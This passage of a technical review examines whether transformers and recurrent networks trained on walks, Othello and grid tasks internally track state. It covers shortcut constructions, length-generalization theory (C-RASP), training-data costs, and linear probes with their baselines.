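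Vafa and colleagues concluded that the taxi models were very far from recovering the street map. The evidence is strong for the two shortest-path models but weaker for the random-walk model. Balogh and Jelasity object that the measures depend on an ad hoc threshold, and the 2024 paper's own checks show that the random-walk model's scores vary greatly with it. With a threshold of 0.1, the model's compression score was 0.16. With 0.0001 it was 0.79, while distinction precision was 1.00 and recall 0.97. With 0.000001, compression reached 0.99 but recall dropped to 0.11. No threshold gave perfect scores on all three measures, though 0.0001 came fairly close.

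The compression measure is also very strict. For each pair of histories, it samples 30 continuations after one and fails the pair if any token in them falls below the probability threshold after the other. On rides with distant destinations, a continuation typically has about 85 moves, so a pair has to pass about 2,500 checks. If lapses were independent, a one-in-3,700 chance of a lapse at each token would be enough to fail half the pairs.

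In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's internal activity to find out why it failed the compression test. They tested 146 pairs of routes, with both routes in a pair ending at the same intersection. Although 94 pairs failed the test, the researchers could read the correct intersection from the network's activity after both routes in every pair. They then kept 60 pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.983 when the destination was one to four moves away and 0.167 when it was 61 to 99 moves away. They could still read the correct intersection after both routes in 99.8% of cases.

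So the model usually did identify the two routes as leading to the same place, and it lost track of its position later, on long rides of a kind rare in its training data. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true intersection after each move, compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691. The original finding about behaviour still holds, because a model that loses track of its position on long rides does not allow the same continuations after equivalent histories, but that behaviour does not show that this model's internal map is incoherent. In the two models trained on shortest paths, however, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify few intersections from the models' activity.

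### Computing the position without storing it

To predict every move as well as possible, a model must determine after each one whether the walker is at an end of the line. In the legal-move walk, that depends on the number of "rights" minus the number of "lefts" over the whole history, so the model must compute this difference, which equals the position minus one.

A recurrent model also has to store the result, and to predict perfectly it needs a different memory state for every position. Suppose its memory were identical after one history that ends on position 2 and another that ends on position 3. After a further "left", its memory and predictions would still be identical in both cases, but the walker would be at the end of the line in only the first, so at least one prediction would be wrong.

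A transformer can go back to the list of moves for each prediction. When the walker is on position 3, it can count the "rights" and "lefts", find that the walker is at neither end, and pass only that fact on to its output. After the next move it can count again from the beginning. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that perfect next-token prediction is possible without a stored state, using a language with only two sequences, ACA and BCB. The second letter is always C, so a network can have exactly the same final-layer activity after A as after B. That activity doesn't contain the information needed to predict the rest of the sequence, but the network can still predict the third letter by looking back at the first.

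Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, argue that this ability to look back removes the pressure on transformers to compress the past into a compact state, and they add a training objective to restore that pressure. But the proof shows only what a transformer could do, and some transformers store the position anyway. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model trained on random walks, which had no extra objective, carries a running estimate of its position from step to step. Erasing the positions stored at earlier steps made the current intersection harder to read from the network's activity, while erasing the earlier moves did not.

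## How can a transformer work out the position without taking every step?

A recurrent model can update its memory once for each move, but a transformer has far fewer layers than a long walk has moves. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if the number of layers it needs grows more slowly than the number of moves. Such a shortcut gives the correct position after every move, whereas in machine learning the word usually means that a network relies on a misleading pattern in its data.

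Some shortcuts would need an impractically large network. One stores the answer to every possible walk. Another splits a walk of 100 moves among ten layers, so each layer would have to store the effects of all 59,049 possible runs of ten moves. Liu and colleagues therefore concentrate on shortcuts that keep the network's width, the number of values a layer computes side by side, manageable as sequences get longer. For a walk on a line, a transformer can count all the moves at once, combine them in pairs, or find the last time the walker touched an end and count from there.

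### Counting all the moves at once

An attention head gives each token so far a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the numbers those tokens carry. The weights usually depend on what the tokens are. If they are all equal, the head computes a plain average. Suppose "right" carries +1, "left" carries −1 and "stay" carries 0. After $t$ moves the head then outputs

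$$\frac{R_t-L_t}{t},$$

and the position in a legal-move walk is one plus $t$ times this average. After the frog's "right, right, stay, left, right" the average is 2/5. Multiplying by 5 gives 2, so the frog is on pad 3. The feedforward part of the layer, which processes each token separately, can do the multiplication if it knows how many moves there have been. Every token computes its own average at the same time, so a single layer gives the position after every move.

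Longer walks need more precise arithmetic. After 100 moves, the averages for neighbouring positions differ by 0.01, and after 10,000 moves by only 0.0001. Liu and colleagues allow for this by letting the number of digits grow with the logarithm of the sequence length.

Counting the moves in each direction is enough to find the position in the legal-move walk. It can give the wrong answer in the clamped walk because moves past either end have no effect, as in the nine-move example from the section on building the test.

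### Combining moves in pairs

One can also treat each move as a rule that sends every position to a new one, and combine the rules before asking where the walker started. On the clamped line the combined rules stay simple. However long a run of moves is, its effect is to shift the walker and then cut the result off at two limits:

$$q \mapsto \min(\max(q+d,\,a),\,b).$$

The shift $d$ is the number of "rights" minus the number of "lefts" in the run. The lower limit $a$ is where the run takes a walker who starts at position 1, and the upper limit $b$ is where it takes a walker who starts at position S. With five positions, a single "right" has a shift of 1 and limits of 2 and 5.

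We can see why this works by imagining five walkers, one on each position, who all follow the same moves. They keep their order and spacing, except that some pile up at an end, and walkers who share a position never separate. At the end of the run, the lowest walkers may be in one pile and the highest in another, and everyone in between has moved by the full shift.

Adding the shifts of two runs and applying the second run to the limits of the first gives the shift and limits of the combined run. The first eight moves of the same example are left, left, right, right, right, left, right, right.

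| Round | Run | Shift | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, left | −2 | 1 and 3 |
| 1 | right, right | +2 | 3 and 5 |
| 1 | right, left | 0 | 1 and 4 |
| 1 | right, right | +2 | 3 and 5 |
| 2 | first four moves | 0 | 3 and 5 |
| 2 | last four moves | +2 | 3 and 5 |
| 3 | all eight moves | +2 | 5 and 5 |

Both limits end up at 5, so the walker is on 5 wherever it started. Plain counting would have given 3.

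Eight moves take three rounds, and 100 moves take seven. To get the position after every move, each token can look up one earlier token in each round, so that it holds the effect of its last two moves, then its last four, then its last eight. Liu and colleagues prove that a method of this kind works for every finite automaton, using a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. For most automata, the network can't summarise a run of inputs in three numbers, so it has to store the state that each starting state leads to.

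### Counting from the last end

On the clamped line, the number of layers doesn't have to grow with the length of the walk, because the model can get the right position by starting from the last visit to an end and adding up the steps since then. The hard part is finding that visit without already knowing the position.

The running count contains enough information to work out the position, even though it is often wrong. If the nine-move example continues with two more "lefts", the walker goes from 5 to 4 to 3, while the count (one plus "rights" minus "lefts") goes from 4 to 3 to 2. A search back from step 11 ends when the highest and lowest counts along the way differ by four, the distance from one end of the line to the other. The counts are 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 0, so the search stops at step 3.

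Between step 3 and step 9 the count rose from 0 to 4 without falling below 0. A walker on position 1 at step 3 would have reached position 5 by step 9, and one that started further right would have run into the right end. So the walker was on 5 at step 9, whatever happened before step 3. It has made two "lefts" since then, so it is on 3.

If the lowest count is more recent than the highest, the walker was on position 1 when the count was lowest, by the same reasoning. If the counts have never differed by four, the walker has not reached the right end, and its position is one plus the current count minus the lowest count so far.

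Liu and colleagues prove that two layers are enough for any length of line and walk. The first attention layer computes the running count, and the second finds the last step at which the walker was at an end of the line. The network still has to get wider, as the attention part grows with the number of positions on the line and the feedforward part with the number of moves. The construction also uses max-pooling, which picks the largest of several values. A feedforward network can replace it, but this requires more layers or far greater width.

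This result is better than the general theory suggests. In 1965, Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that any finite automaton can be built as a cascade of simple parts, in which each part reads the input and the states of the parts before it. A large class of automata, called solvable, needs only two kinds of part, a counter that wraps round and a flip-flop, which is a two-state memory that each input sets, resets or leaves unchanged. A single transformer layer can simulate either part, so a transformer can track any solvable automaton with a number of layers that doesn't grow with the length of the sequence.

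The bounded line needs only flip-flops, but it is an extreme case for this kind of decomposition. The general bound on the number of layers rises with the number of states. For automata that are not solvable, such as the one that rearranges five objects, no fixed number of layers works at every length unless two classes of problems that most complexity theorists believe are different are the same. Combining moves in pairs still works for these automata.

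### What training finds

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, including clamped lines of four and nine positions. The sequences were 100 moves long, with the true states as labels. They trained 20 models for each automaton at each depth and tested them on 2,048 new sequences. For every automaton, at least one model got more than 99% of the states right.

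The best runs hide a lot of variation. Accuracy often swung widely during training, and some networks lost ground they had already gained. The clamped line was an exception:

| Task | Layers | Best run | Median run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamped line, nine positions | 1 | 92.2% | 91.4% |
| Clamped line, nine positions | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Two-state counter | 2 | 99.8% | 83.0% |
| Two-state counter | 8 | 99.7% | 84.9% |
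| Rearranging five objects | 8 | 51.8% | 37.6% |
| Rearranging five objects | 16 | 99.9% | 99.1% |

The transformers learned the two-state counter, also known as parity, much less reliably than the line, even though the line has nine positions. Liu and colleagues found that tasks that need only memory were the easiest, and tasks that involve a ring or a rearrangement were harder. The jump from one layer to two on the nine-position line also fits their construction, because a one-layer network can count but has no second layer in which to look for the last end the walk reached.

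In a four-layer network trained on that line, a head in the first layer spread its attention weight evenly over all earlier moves, a pattern also seen in other networks trained on walks. In the last layer, some heads put most of their weight on steps where the walker was at the left end, and others on steps where it was at the right end. These heads put no weight on anything before the most recent such step.

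That closely matches counting from the last end, but the evidence is preliminary. It comes from attention patterns on a few example walks, and Liu and colleagues could interpret only a small number of simple models. They don't claim that the network carries out their construction. The networks were also trained with the true positions as labels, so these results don't show that next-token prediction would lead to the same solution.

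### Unusual counts and longer sequences

Liu and colleagues measured the weaknesses of these shortcuts mostly on parity and brackets, and hardly at all on the line. In their parity experiment, accuracy dropped when ones were more or less common than in training, which suggests how a shortcut can fail. A transformer can solve parity by counting the ones and then checking whether the total is odd or even. Its feedforward part has to learn the second step separately for each total, so it may be wrong about totals that were rare in training.

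To check this explanation, the researchers sorted the test sequences by the number of ones. The transformers' accuracy fell as that number moved away from the usual range. It fell further for low counts than for high counts, perhaps because low counts in training occur mostly near the start of a sequence, while in the test they also occurred near the end. When the researchers shifted the step numbers at random during training, accuracy on low counts improved a lot. The LSTM, which can flip its state each time it reads a one, made no mistakes.

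The clamped line may have the same weakness. If all three moves are equally likely, the number of "rights" minus the number of "lefts" after 100 moves is usually within about 8 of zero. If "right" has a probability of one half and the other moves a quarter each, the difference averages 25, although the walker still has the same few positions. A network that relies on this difference would then have to handle values that were rare in training. This can't happen in the legal-move walk, because the difference always lies between 0 and S − 1.

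Liu and colleagues trained models on sequences of 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 128, using parity and the 31-state bracket task. The transformers' accuracy dropped sharply beyond the training length, while the LSTM's stayed at 100%. Randomly shifting the step numbers or removing them improved the transformers' accuracy, but neither change raised it to 100%.

Only one of these tests uses the line. In that test, which had nine positions, two ways of encoding the step number gave similar accuracy at the training length of 40. At length 80, the usual encoding, based on waves of different frequencies, did significantly worse than one that grows in proportion to the step number. The choice of encoding therefore affects how well the model handles longer walks on the line, but this comparison doesn't show why.

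They also made a transformer take every step by giving it a scratchpad, a sequence in which each move is followed by the resulting state, and biasing its attention towards recent tokens. The transformer could then compute each state from the previous state and the latest move, and it stayed correct on longer sequences. The scratchpad alone didn't help on longer sequences, since a network can still use the same shortcut as before without using the written states. This method is slower than the shortcut because the network has to produce the states one after another.

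### A language for what works at any length

Theoretical work in 2026 has tried to predict which tasks a transformer can learn from short sequences and perform on sequences of any length. Much of it uses C-RASP, a small programming language. A C-RASP program evaluates true-or-false statements and computes counts at every step of a sequence. It can use earlier steps only by counting how many satisfy some statement. It can then add and subtract these counts and compare the result with a constant. Each count corresponds to an attention head with equal weights, so a C-RASP program is an elaborate version of the counting shortcut.

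Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give a program for brackets nested at most four deep, which is the legal-move walk on five positions without "stay". Written in terms of moves, its main conditions are

$$\#\text{right}-\#\text{left}\ge 0,\qquad \#\text{right}-\#\text{left}\le 4.$$

The program checks that both conditions have held at every step so far, meaning that the number of steps where either failed is zero. After "right, left, left", the difference is −1 and the number of failures is 1. Another "right" brings the difference back to 0, but the number of failures stays at 1, so the program still rejects the sequence. Adding "stay" changes nothing, because the program doesn't count it.

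In 2025, Xinting Huang and colleagues proved a link between C-RASP and learning. They considered an idealised form of training that picks the simplest transformer that is correct on every sequence up to a given length. If the task has a C-RASP program, then once that length is large enough, this procedure finds a transformer that is correct at all lengths. Real training uses only a sample of sequences and isn't guaranteed to find the simplest solution.

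The proof also doesn't establish how long the training sequences have to be. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues show that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from an upper limit on the size of a C-RASP program, even for programs that correspond to two-layer transformers. Such an algorithm could be used to decide whether any polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, which mathematicians have proved no algorithm can do. For a restricted version of C-RASP, equivalent to transformers that compute with a fixed number of digits, a sufficient length can be computed, and it grows exponentially with program size in the worst case. These results concern all programs of a given size, so they don't imply that the five-position line needs long training walks.

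### Does the theory separate the two walks?

In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) showed that a finite-automaton task has a C-RASP program exactly when it can be built by chaining together bounded brackets. Their result is a counterpart to the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, which relies on the flip-flop, a building block that has no C-RASP program.

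A clamped walk on two positions is a flip-flop, because "right" always puts the walker on 2, "left" always puts it on 1 and "stay" leaves it where it is. To know the position, a model has to find the most recent move other than "stay". Counting with an equal-weight average is poorly suited to this, because after 1,000 moves it gives the latest move a weight of one thousandth, the same as the first.

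Longer clamped lines contain a flip-flop too, because a long enough run of "rights" or "lefts" takes the walker to one end from anywhere. Yang, Veseli and colleagues don't discuss these lines, but they give a condition that every finite-automaton task with a C-RASP program must satisfy:

$$(x\,y^{\omega})^{\omega}\,x=(x\,y^{\omega})^{\omega}.$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are any two runs of moves, and the exponent $\omega$ means repeating a run until another repetition has no effect. The two sides must have the same effect from every state. Let $x$ be "right" and $y$ be "left". In the clamped walk, the right-hand side always leaves the walker on 1, while the left-hand side has one more "right" and leaves the walker on 2. The condition therefore fails for every clamped line with at least two positions, and none of them has a C-RASP program.

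In the legal-move walk, repeating "left" eventually takes the walker off the line. The sequence is then illegal whatever follows, so the extra "right" makes no difference. Satisfying the condition doesn't guarantee that a program exists, but the counting program above shows that one exists for this walk.

The theory therefore suggests that a transformer trained on short clamped walks will go wrong on much longer ones, while one trained on legal-move walks can stay correct. This doesn't mean transformers can't track the clamped walk, since two layers were enough for 100% accuracy on walks of 100 moves. The classification also applies to transformers without step numbers, whereas Liu and colleagues' main experiments used them. Step numbers enlarge the set of tasks a transformer can extend to longer sequences, and Yang, Veseli and colleagues leave classifying that larger set to future work.

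Their experiments support the separation in the smallest cases. They trained transformers without step numbers on 125 tasks to predict the automaton's state after each symbol in sequences of up to 50 symbols, then tested them on sequences of up to 500. The tasks included the flip-flop and the legal-move walks on two and three positions without "stay". On tasks with a C-RASP program, accuracy stayed close to perfect well beyond the training length. On the others it collapsed, usually soon after the training length, and ten times as much training data didn't change the pattern. For each task they chose the network settings that worked best on the longest sequences, so the successes show what is possible with well-chosen settings.

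*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) later compared seven theories with the results of training small transformers. C-RASP did best on length generalization, with 13 correct predictions out of 16, but one of its three errors concerned brackets of one type nested at most four deep, which is again the five-position line without "stay". The transformers learned this task at every length up to 256 when they trained on that length, but when they trained only on lengths up to 32, none of the 27 combinations of model size and position encoding stayed accurate up to 256.

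The two studies used different measures of success. Altabaa and colleagues had the network mark which symbols could come next after each symbol, and they required 90% of sequences to be free of mistakes. If mistakes are independent, that requires an error rate below about 1 in 2,400 symbols at length 256. They also trained on shorter sequences and tried five random starting points for each combination. Yang, Veseli and colleagues tried up to 1,000 for each task until they had five that were perfect at the training lengths. It is therefore unclear whether the five-position line is a real exception to the theory or the solution is just hard to find.

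C-RASP can also underestimate what transformers can learn. In one of Altabaa and colleagues' tasks, the network has to find an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and report what followed it. No C-RASP program can do this, because C-RASP lacks attention that depends on what the tokens are. Yet transformers with 5 of the 27 combinations learned the task and stayed accurate on longer sequences. Counting from the last end the walk reached also depends on attention that picks out particular steps. So the lack of a C-RASP program is a reason to expect trouble on long clamped walks, but it doesn't rule out success.

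### The cost in training data

A transformer may need far more training data than a recurrent model, even when the test sequences are no longer than the training sequences. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs learned a task. The study took more than 200,000 training runs. One task was addition modulo 5, which amounts to a walk on a ring of five positions where each token moves the walker forward by 0 to 4 places.

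With the correct position as the label after every move, the numbers of training sequences were as follows:

| Length of sequences | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10 | 3,900 | 70 |
| Exactly 20 | 9,200 | 39 |
| Exactly 30 | 20,800 | 31 |
| Anything from 2 to 20 | about 2 million | 80 |
| Anything from 2 to 30 | not learned | 47 |

The LSTM needed fewer training sequences as they got longer, since a longer sequence contains more examples of the same update, but the transformer needed more. The transformer also had much more difficulty with a mixture of lengths than with a single length.

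These figures don't apply directly to the bounded line, which Ebrahimi and colleagues didn't test. StateBench classifies the ring as harder than the line, and Liu and colleagues also found that rings were harder for transformers to learn.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested whether a model reuses what it learns at one length by calculating a sharing factor for lengths 2 to 10. They added up the training sequences that nine separate models would need, one for each length, and divided the total by the number that a single model would need to learn all nine lengths. A factor well above 1 means that practice at one length helps with the others. The LSTM's factor was well above 1 whether it received the position after every move or only the final position. The transformer's factor was around 1 or below in every format.

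For lengths up to 20, the transformer needed about 1,700 sequences instead of 2 million when it could write out the positions one by one after reading the whole sequence. But its sharing factor in this format was only 0.28, so one model for all nine lengths needed three to four times as much data as nine separate models combined. Across formats and network types, the models with high sharing factors were also the ones that stayed correct on sequences longer than those in training.

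## Is the position represented inside a trained network?

A network that predicts legal-move walks as well as possible must work out the position or something equivalent to it. Its predictions don't show where in the network this happens or how the result is represented. To find out, researchers examine the network's internal activity, the list of numbers that each layer computes for each token.

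### Reading the activity and changing it

The usual tool is a linear probe. If $a$ is the list of numbers at one layer after some move, a linear probe for the position computes

$$\hat q = w\cdot a + b.$$

The researcher runs the network on walks with known positions, without changing its weights, and chooses the $w$ and $b$ that give the smallest error. The researcher then tests the same $w$ and $b$ on new walks. A common score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in position that the probe accounts for. It is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always predicts the average position.

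Researchers keep the probe simple so that it can't compute the position itself. A probe powerful enough to count moves could work out the position from any network that merely copies the moves into its activations.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might never use it. To test whether it does, a researcher can intervene by altering the activity while the network is running, so that the probe reads a different state, and checking whether the predictions change to match. On a five-position line, if the network uses the position, changing the probe's reading from position 4 to position 5 in this way should cut the probability of "right" from one third to almost zero.

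### The Othello experiments

Both methods became prominent in this field through the board game Othello, in which each new disc flips lines of enclosed opposing discs. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than about 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, reduced the error to 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

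The intervention edited the network's activity to change the colour of one disc, and the network's top predictions were then compared with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 when the activity was not edited. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that the nonlinear probes didn't convince her because such a probe might itself compute the board from a compressed copy of the moves. The poor result on the untrained network counts against this, but training could also make the moves easier to read.

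She changed her mind after Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that linear probes work if they classify discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, instead of black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.5%. Nanda and colleagues could also intervene by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the network's activity, which left only 0.10 errors per case.

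A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher looked for the wrong quantity. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, found another case in a transformer trained to solve Sudoku. Probes for the digit in each cell were correct about 80% of the time. In the middle layers, probes for whether a digit already appeared in a given row, column or box were always correct. Those facts determine where a digit can go.

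People still disagree about how the Othello network computes the board. Mitchell describes a 2024 analysis by student researchers, who concluded that the network uses a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules. One such rule is roughly "if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as yours". Individual rules are sometimes wrong, but together they nearly always give the right board. Mitchell thinks a network like this lacks an abstract model of the game and couldn't easily adapt to a larger board. But eight layers can't replay 60 moves one at a time, so any solution has to do many checks in parallel. Even a systematic method might therefore look like a collection of local rules when researchers examine the network's internals.

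There is also evidence that the network doesn't rely only on its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the network often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board. Interventions on the board still worked at that stage of the game, so the network probably combines the board with some simpler way of finding legal moves.

### Belief states

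The moves in Othello determine the board exactly, but in many other worlds the tokens leave the state uncertain. The best predictor then needs a probability for each possible state. This set of probabilities, called a belief state, captures everything in the past tokens that helps predict future ones.

For example, suppose a listener knows that there are five lily pads but tunes in long after the frog set off. The frog is then on each end pad with probability 2/13 and on each of the others with probability 3/13. A "right" from pad 1 has a probability of 2/13 × 1/2, and a "right" from pad 2, 3 or 4 has a probability of 3/13 × 1/3, which is the same. After one "right" the frog is therefore equally likely to be on pad 2, 3, 4 or 5. A second "right" can't have come from pad 5, so now it is equally likely to be on 3, 4 or 5. If the next call is "stay", pad 5 becomes more likely, because a frog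 there stays half the time and a frog on 3 or 4 only a third of the time. The probabilities become 2/7, 2/7 and 3/7. In general, if $\eta(i)$ is the probability of state $i$ and the next token is $x$, the new probability of state $j$ is

$$\eta'(j)=\frac{\sum_i \eta(i)\,T^{(x)}_{ij}}{\sum_{i,k}\eta(i)\,T^{(x)}_{ik}},$$

where $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that a world in state $i$ produces $x$ and moves to $j$. In the standard line task the starting position is known, so the belief state always puts all its probability on one position.

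Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states in small transformers. In one of their worlds, which has three hidden states and three tokens, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points that can occur form a fractal. A linear map from the 64 numbers in the network's residual stream to the belief states reproduced the fractal, including on held-out data. The pattern emerged gradually during training. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, it collapsed to a point, so the regression could not produce the fractal from just any pairing of inputs and belief states.

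Another of their worlds poses the same problem as the inner positions of the line, where different states allow the same next moves. It repeats a three-bit pattern of two random bits and a third that is 1 if the first two differ. The observer has to work out where in the pattern the sequence is. Many of the 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next bit, but the network still represented them differently. Distances between states in its activity matched distances between belief states with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions. The researchers found this match only when they combined the activity of all layers. The final layer, which only has to produce the next prediction, had lost some of the distinctions.

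Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses these representations. They cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so good prediction doesn't require a linear representation.

Later work has found weaker versions of this in more natural settings. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports a similar but noisier fractal in a pretrained language model. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), the researchers hid a variable with eight possible values in ordinary-looking text. A probe on the trained model correctly identified the current value 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer.

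### Walkers that must arrive on time

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* applies these ideas to walks on a grid, a world much closer to the line. Each walk starts at (0,0) and lasts exactly 20 moves. In the first of three variants, the walker must end at (0,0). In the second, it ends at (−4,0) or (4,0) with equal probability. In the third, it must end at (0,0) without entering the blocked squares at (±1,0) and (±3,0). The networks learn by next-token prediction and see at most the first eight moves.

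The grid is really two lines. If the walker is at (x, y), let $u=x+y$ and $v=x-y$. Every move changes both by exactly one, and in the first variant the two change independently. With $\tau$ moves left,

$$P(u\text{ rises})=\tfrac12\left(1-\frac{u}{\tau}\right),\qquad P(v\text{ rises})=\tfrac12\left(1-\frac{v}{\tau}\right).$$

After "right, right, up, right" the walker is at (3,1), so $u=4$, $v=2$ and 16 moves are left. The next move lowers $u$ with probability 5/8 and $v$ with probability 9/16. "Left" lowers both, so its probability is 45/128, or about 35%. "Right" raises both and has a probability of about 16%.

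All 36 of the study's transformers, with one or two layers, came within 0.014% of the best possible loss.

### How the transformer computes the position

The first attention layer does most of the work, and it does so by averaging:

1. The attention head gives nearly equal weight to every move so far.
2. Each move contributes a direction code, which depends only on the move, and a time code, which depends only on the step at which it came. In the network that the researchers analysed most closely, any interaction between the two made up less than 0.002% of the variation.
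3. The codes for "right" and "left" point in opposite directions, and so do the codes for "up" and "down". Opposite moves therefore cancel in the average.
4. The average of the time codes is the same for all walks of the same length, so it shows how many moves the walker has made.

If $d$ is a direction code, $p_i$ is the time code of step $i$ and $b$ is a constant, the head's output after $t$ moves is approximately

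$$b+\frac{x_t}{t}\,d_{\text{right}}+\frac{y_t}{t}\,d_{\text{up}}+\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}p_i.$$

For the walk to (3,1), the middle terms are three quarters of the code for "right" and one quarter of the code for "up". This is a two-dimensional version of the counting shortcut that works for the legal-move walk. Liu and colleagues found signs of counting in networks trained on the true positions, whereas these networks were trained only on moves.

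The output contains the position divided by the number of moves, $t$. Recovering the position means multiplying by $t$, and a linear probe can't multiply two quantities that both vary. A linear probe for position would therefore do worse on walks of mixed lengths, much as the first Othello probes did when they were trained to detect black and white pieces.

The researchers probed for $x_t/t$, $y_t/t$ and $\log t$, and could read all three easily. They also fitted the reverse map, from these three numbers to the network's activity after attention, and got an $R^2$ of 0.86 to 0.99. This is a much stronger result than a successful probe, because it means that three numbers account for most of the variation in activity that has at least 32 dimensions.

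The reverse fit used activity averaged over all routes that reach the same square at the same step. This averaging hides differences between routes, including those from the latest move, which still contributes directly to the activity after attention. The fit therefore shows how the network arranges the states, but not how similar the activity is for two routes to the same state.

### Squares that look alike one step ahead

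The blocked squares in the third variant allow a test like the one with the three-bit pattern, because (−2,0), (0,0) and (2,0) have the same next-move probabilities. "Up, right, right, down" leads to (2,0) and "up, down, up, down" leads back to (0,0), so the best next prediction is the same after both. The best predictions differ one move later, because a walker at (2,1) still has to get home.

The transformers still represented the three squares differently after attention. The mechanism suggests that this happens because averaging the moves gives a different result for each square, whether or not the difference is useful at that moment. The network needs the average elsewhere on the grid, and merging these three squares would take extra computation. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the network plans ahead.

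The feedforward part of the layer then turns the position into predictions for the particular variant. To show this, the researchers measured how similarly two networks arrange the same states, using a score that is 1 when the arrangements match up to rotation and scale. After attention, well-trained networks from different variants scored 0.95 to 0.97, about as high as networks from the same variant. The one-layer networks for the blocked grid were less similar to the others, with scores down to 0.72. After the feedforward part, scores across variants dropped sharply, for example from 0.82 to 0.43 between the first variant and the one-layer blocked-grid networks.

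### Recurrent networks hold the position differently

The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks, half LSTMs and half GRUs. The networks' losses were essentially the best possible, apart from small gaps for the smallest ones on the blocked grid. Linear probes could also read the position and the time from the networks' memory. But the reverse fit was only 0.48 to 0.79, so the three numbers left much more of the activity unexplained. The networks had no separate stage that held the position before they turned it into predictions.

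The position is easier to isolate in the transformer, which is slightly odd because a recurrent network has to store the position and a transformer doesn't. One possible reason is that a recurrent network has to use the same memory to produce the next prediction and to carry information forward, while a transformer can count in one layer and predict in the next. Whatever the reason, a network can still track the position well when its representation of it is messy.

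### What a probe can find in an untrained network

The grid-walker study includes no untrained networks for comparison, and on this kind of task they matter a great deal. Take a transformer with random weights and feed it legal-move walks on the line. With small random weights, attention is close to uniform. Each of the three moves has a random code, so after $t$ moves the head's output is roughly

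$$\frac{R_t}{t}\,d_{\text{right}}+\frac{L_t}{t}\,d_{\text{left}}+\frac{t-R_t-L_t}{t}\,d_{\text{stay}}+\text{a time code}.$$

Three random codes in 64 dimensions almost never lie on one line, so a linear probe can separate the share of "rights" from the share of "lefts". If all the walks are 100 moves long, subtracting the share of "lefts" from the share of "rights", multiplying by 100 and adding one gives the position. The probe would therefore read the position almost perfectly from a network that has learned nothing. The time code needs no training either. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) shows that a randomly initialised transformer carries information about token order after one attention layer.

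The problem also arises in less simple tasks. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated a world with two hidden variables and found that a linear probe could read both almost perfectly from a random network about 100 units wide. The reverse fit, which predicts the network's activity from the variables, better distinguished trained networks from random ones. At larger widths, it was about 0.2 for random networks and 0.99 for networks trained with a penalty on large weights. For networks trained without the penalty it was 0.78, although the probe still scored 1.00. A low reverse fit therefore means that much of the activity reflects other things, but the variables can still be present.

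By this standard, the grid-walker result is more convincing than a successful probe alone would be. The arrangement of the direction codes looks like a product of training. In a random network the codes for "right" and "left" aren't opposite, so "right, left" and "up, down" would produce different averages even though both lead back to the start. In the trained networks, the codes for opposite directions cancel. Training seems to have contributed more by removing information that the predictions don't need than by making the position available. Running the reverse fit on untrained copies of the same networks would test this directly.

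The clamped walk is a better test for probes because counting moves no longer gives the right position. Even so, with five positions and uniformly random moves, the best linear function of the raw list of moves accounts for about 83% of the variation in the position. This function gives recent moves more weight than old ones. An $R^2$ of 0.8 from a probe would therefore be no evidence that the network tracks the position.

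A probe's score should be compared with at least two others, the same probe's score on the raw moves and its score on an untrained network. In *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025), some features of the simulated world were no easier to read from the trained network than from an untrained one, unless the researchers had added the probe's error to the training objective.

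Nanda and colleagues report about 35% accuracy for their linear probe on an untrained Othello network. That is too low to be a useful baseline, since always answering "empty" is right about 53% of the time, according to the 2022 Othello paper. The 73% that the 2022 paper got from an untrained network, for black and white, is a more demanding baseline, and the trained network's 99.5% is still well above it.

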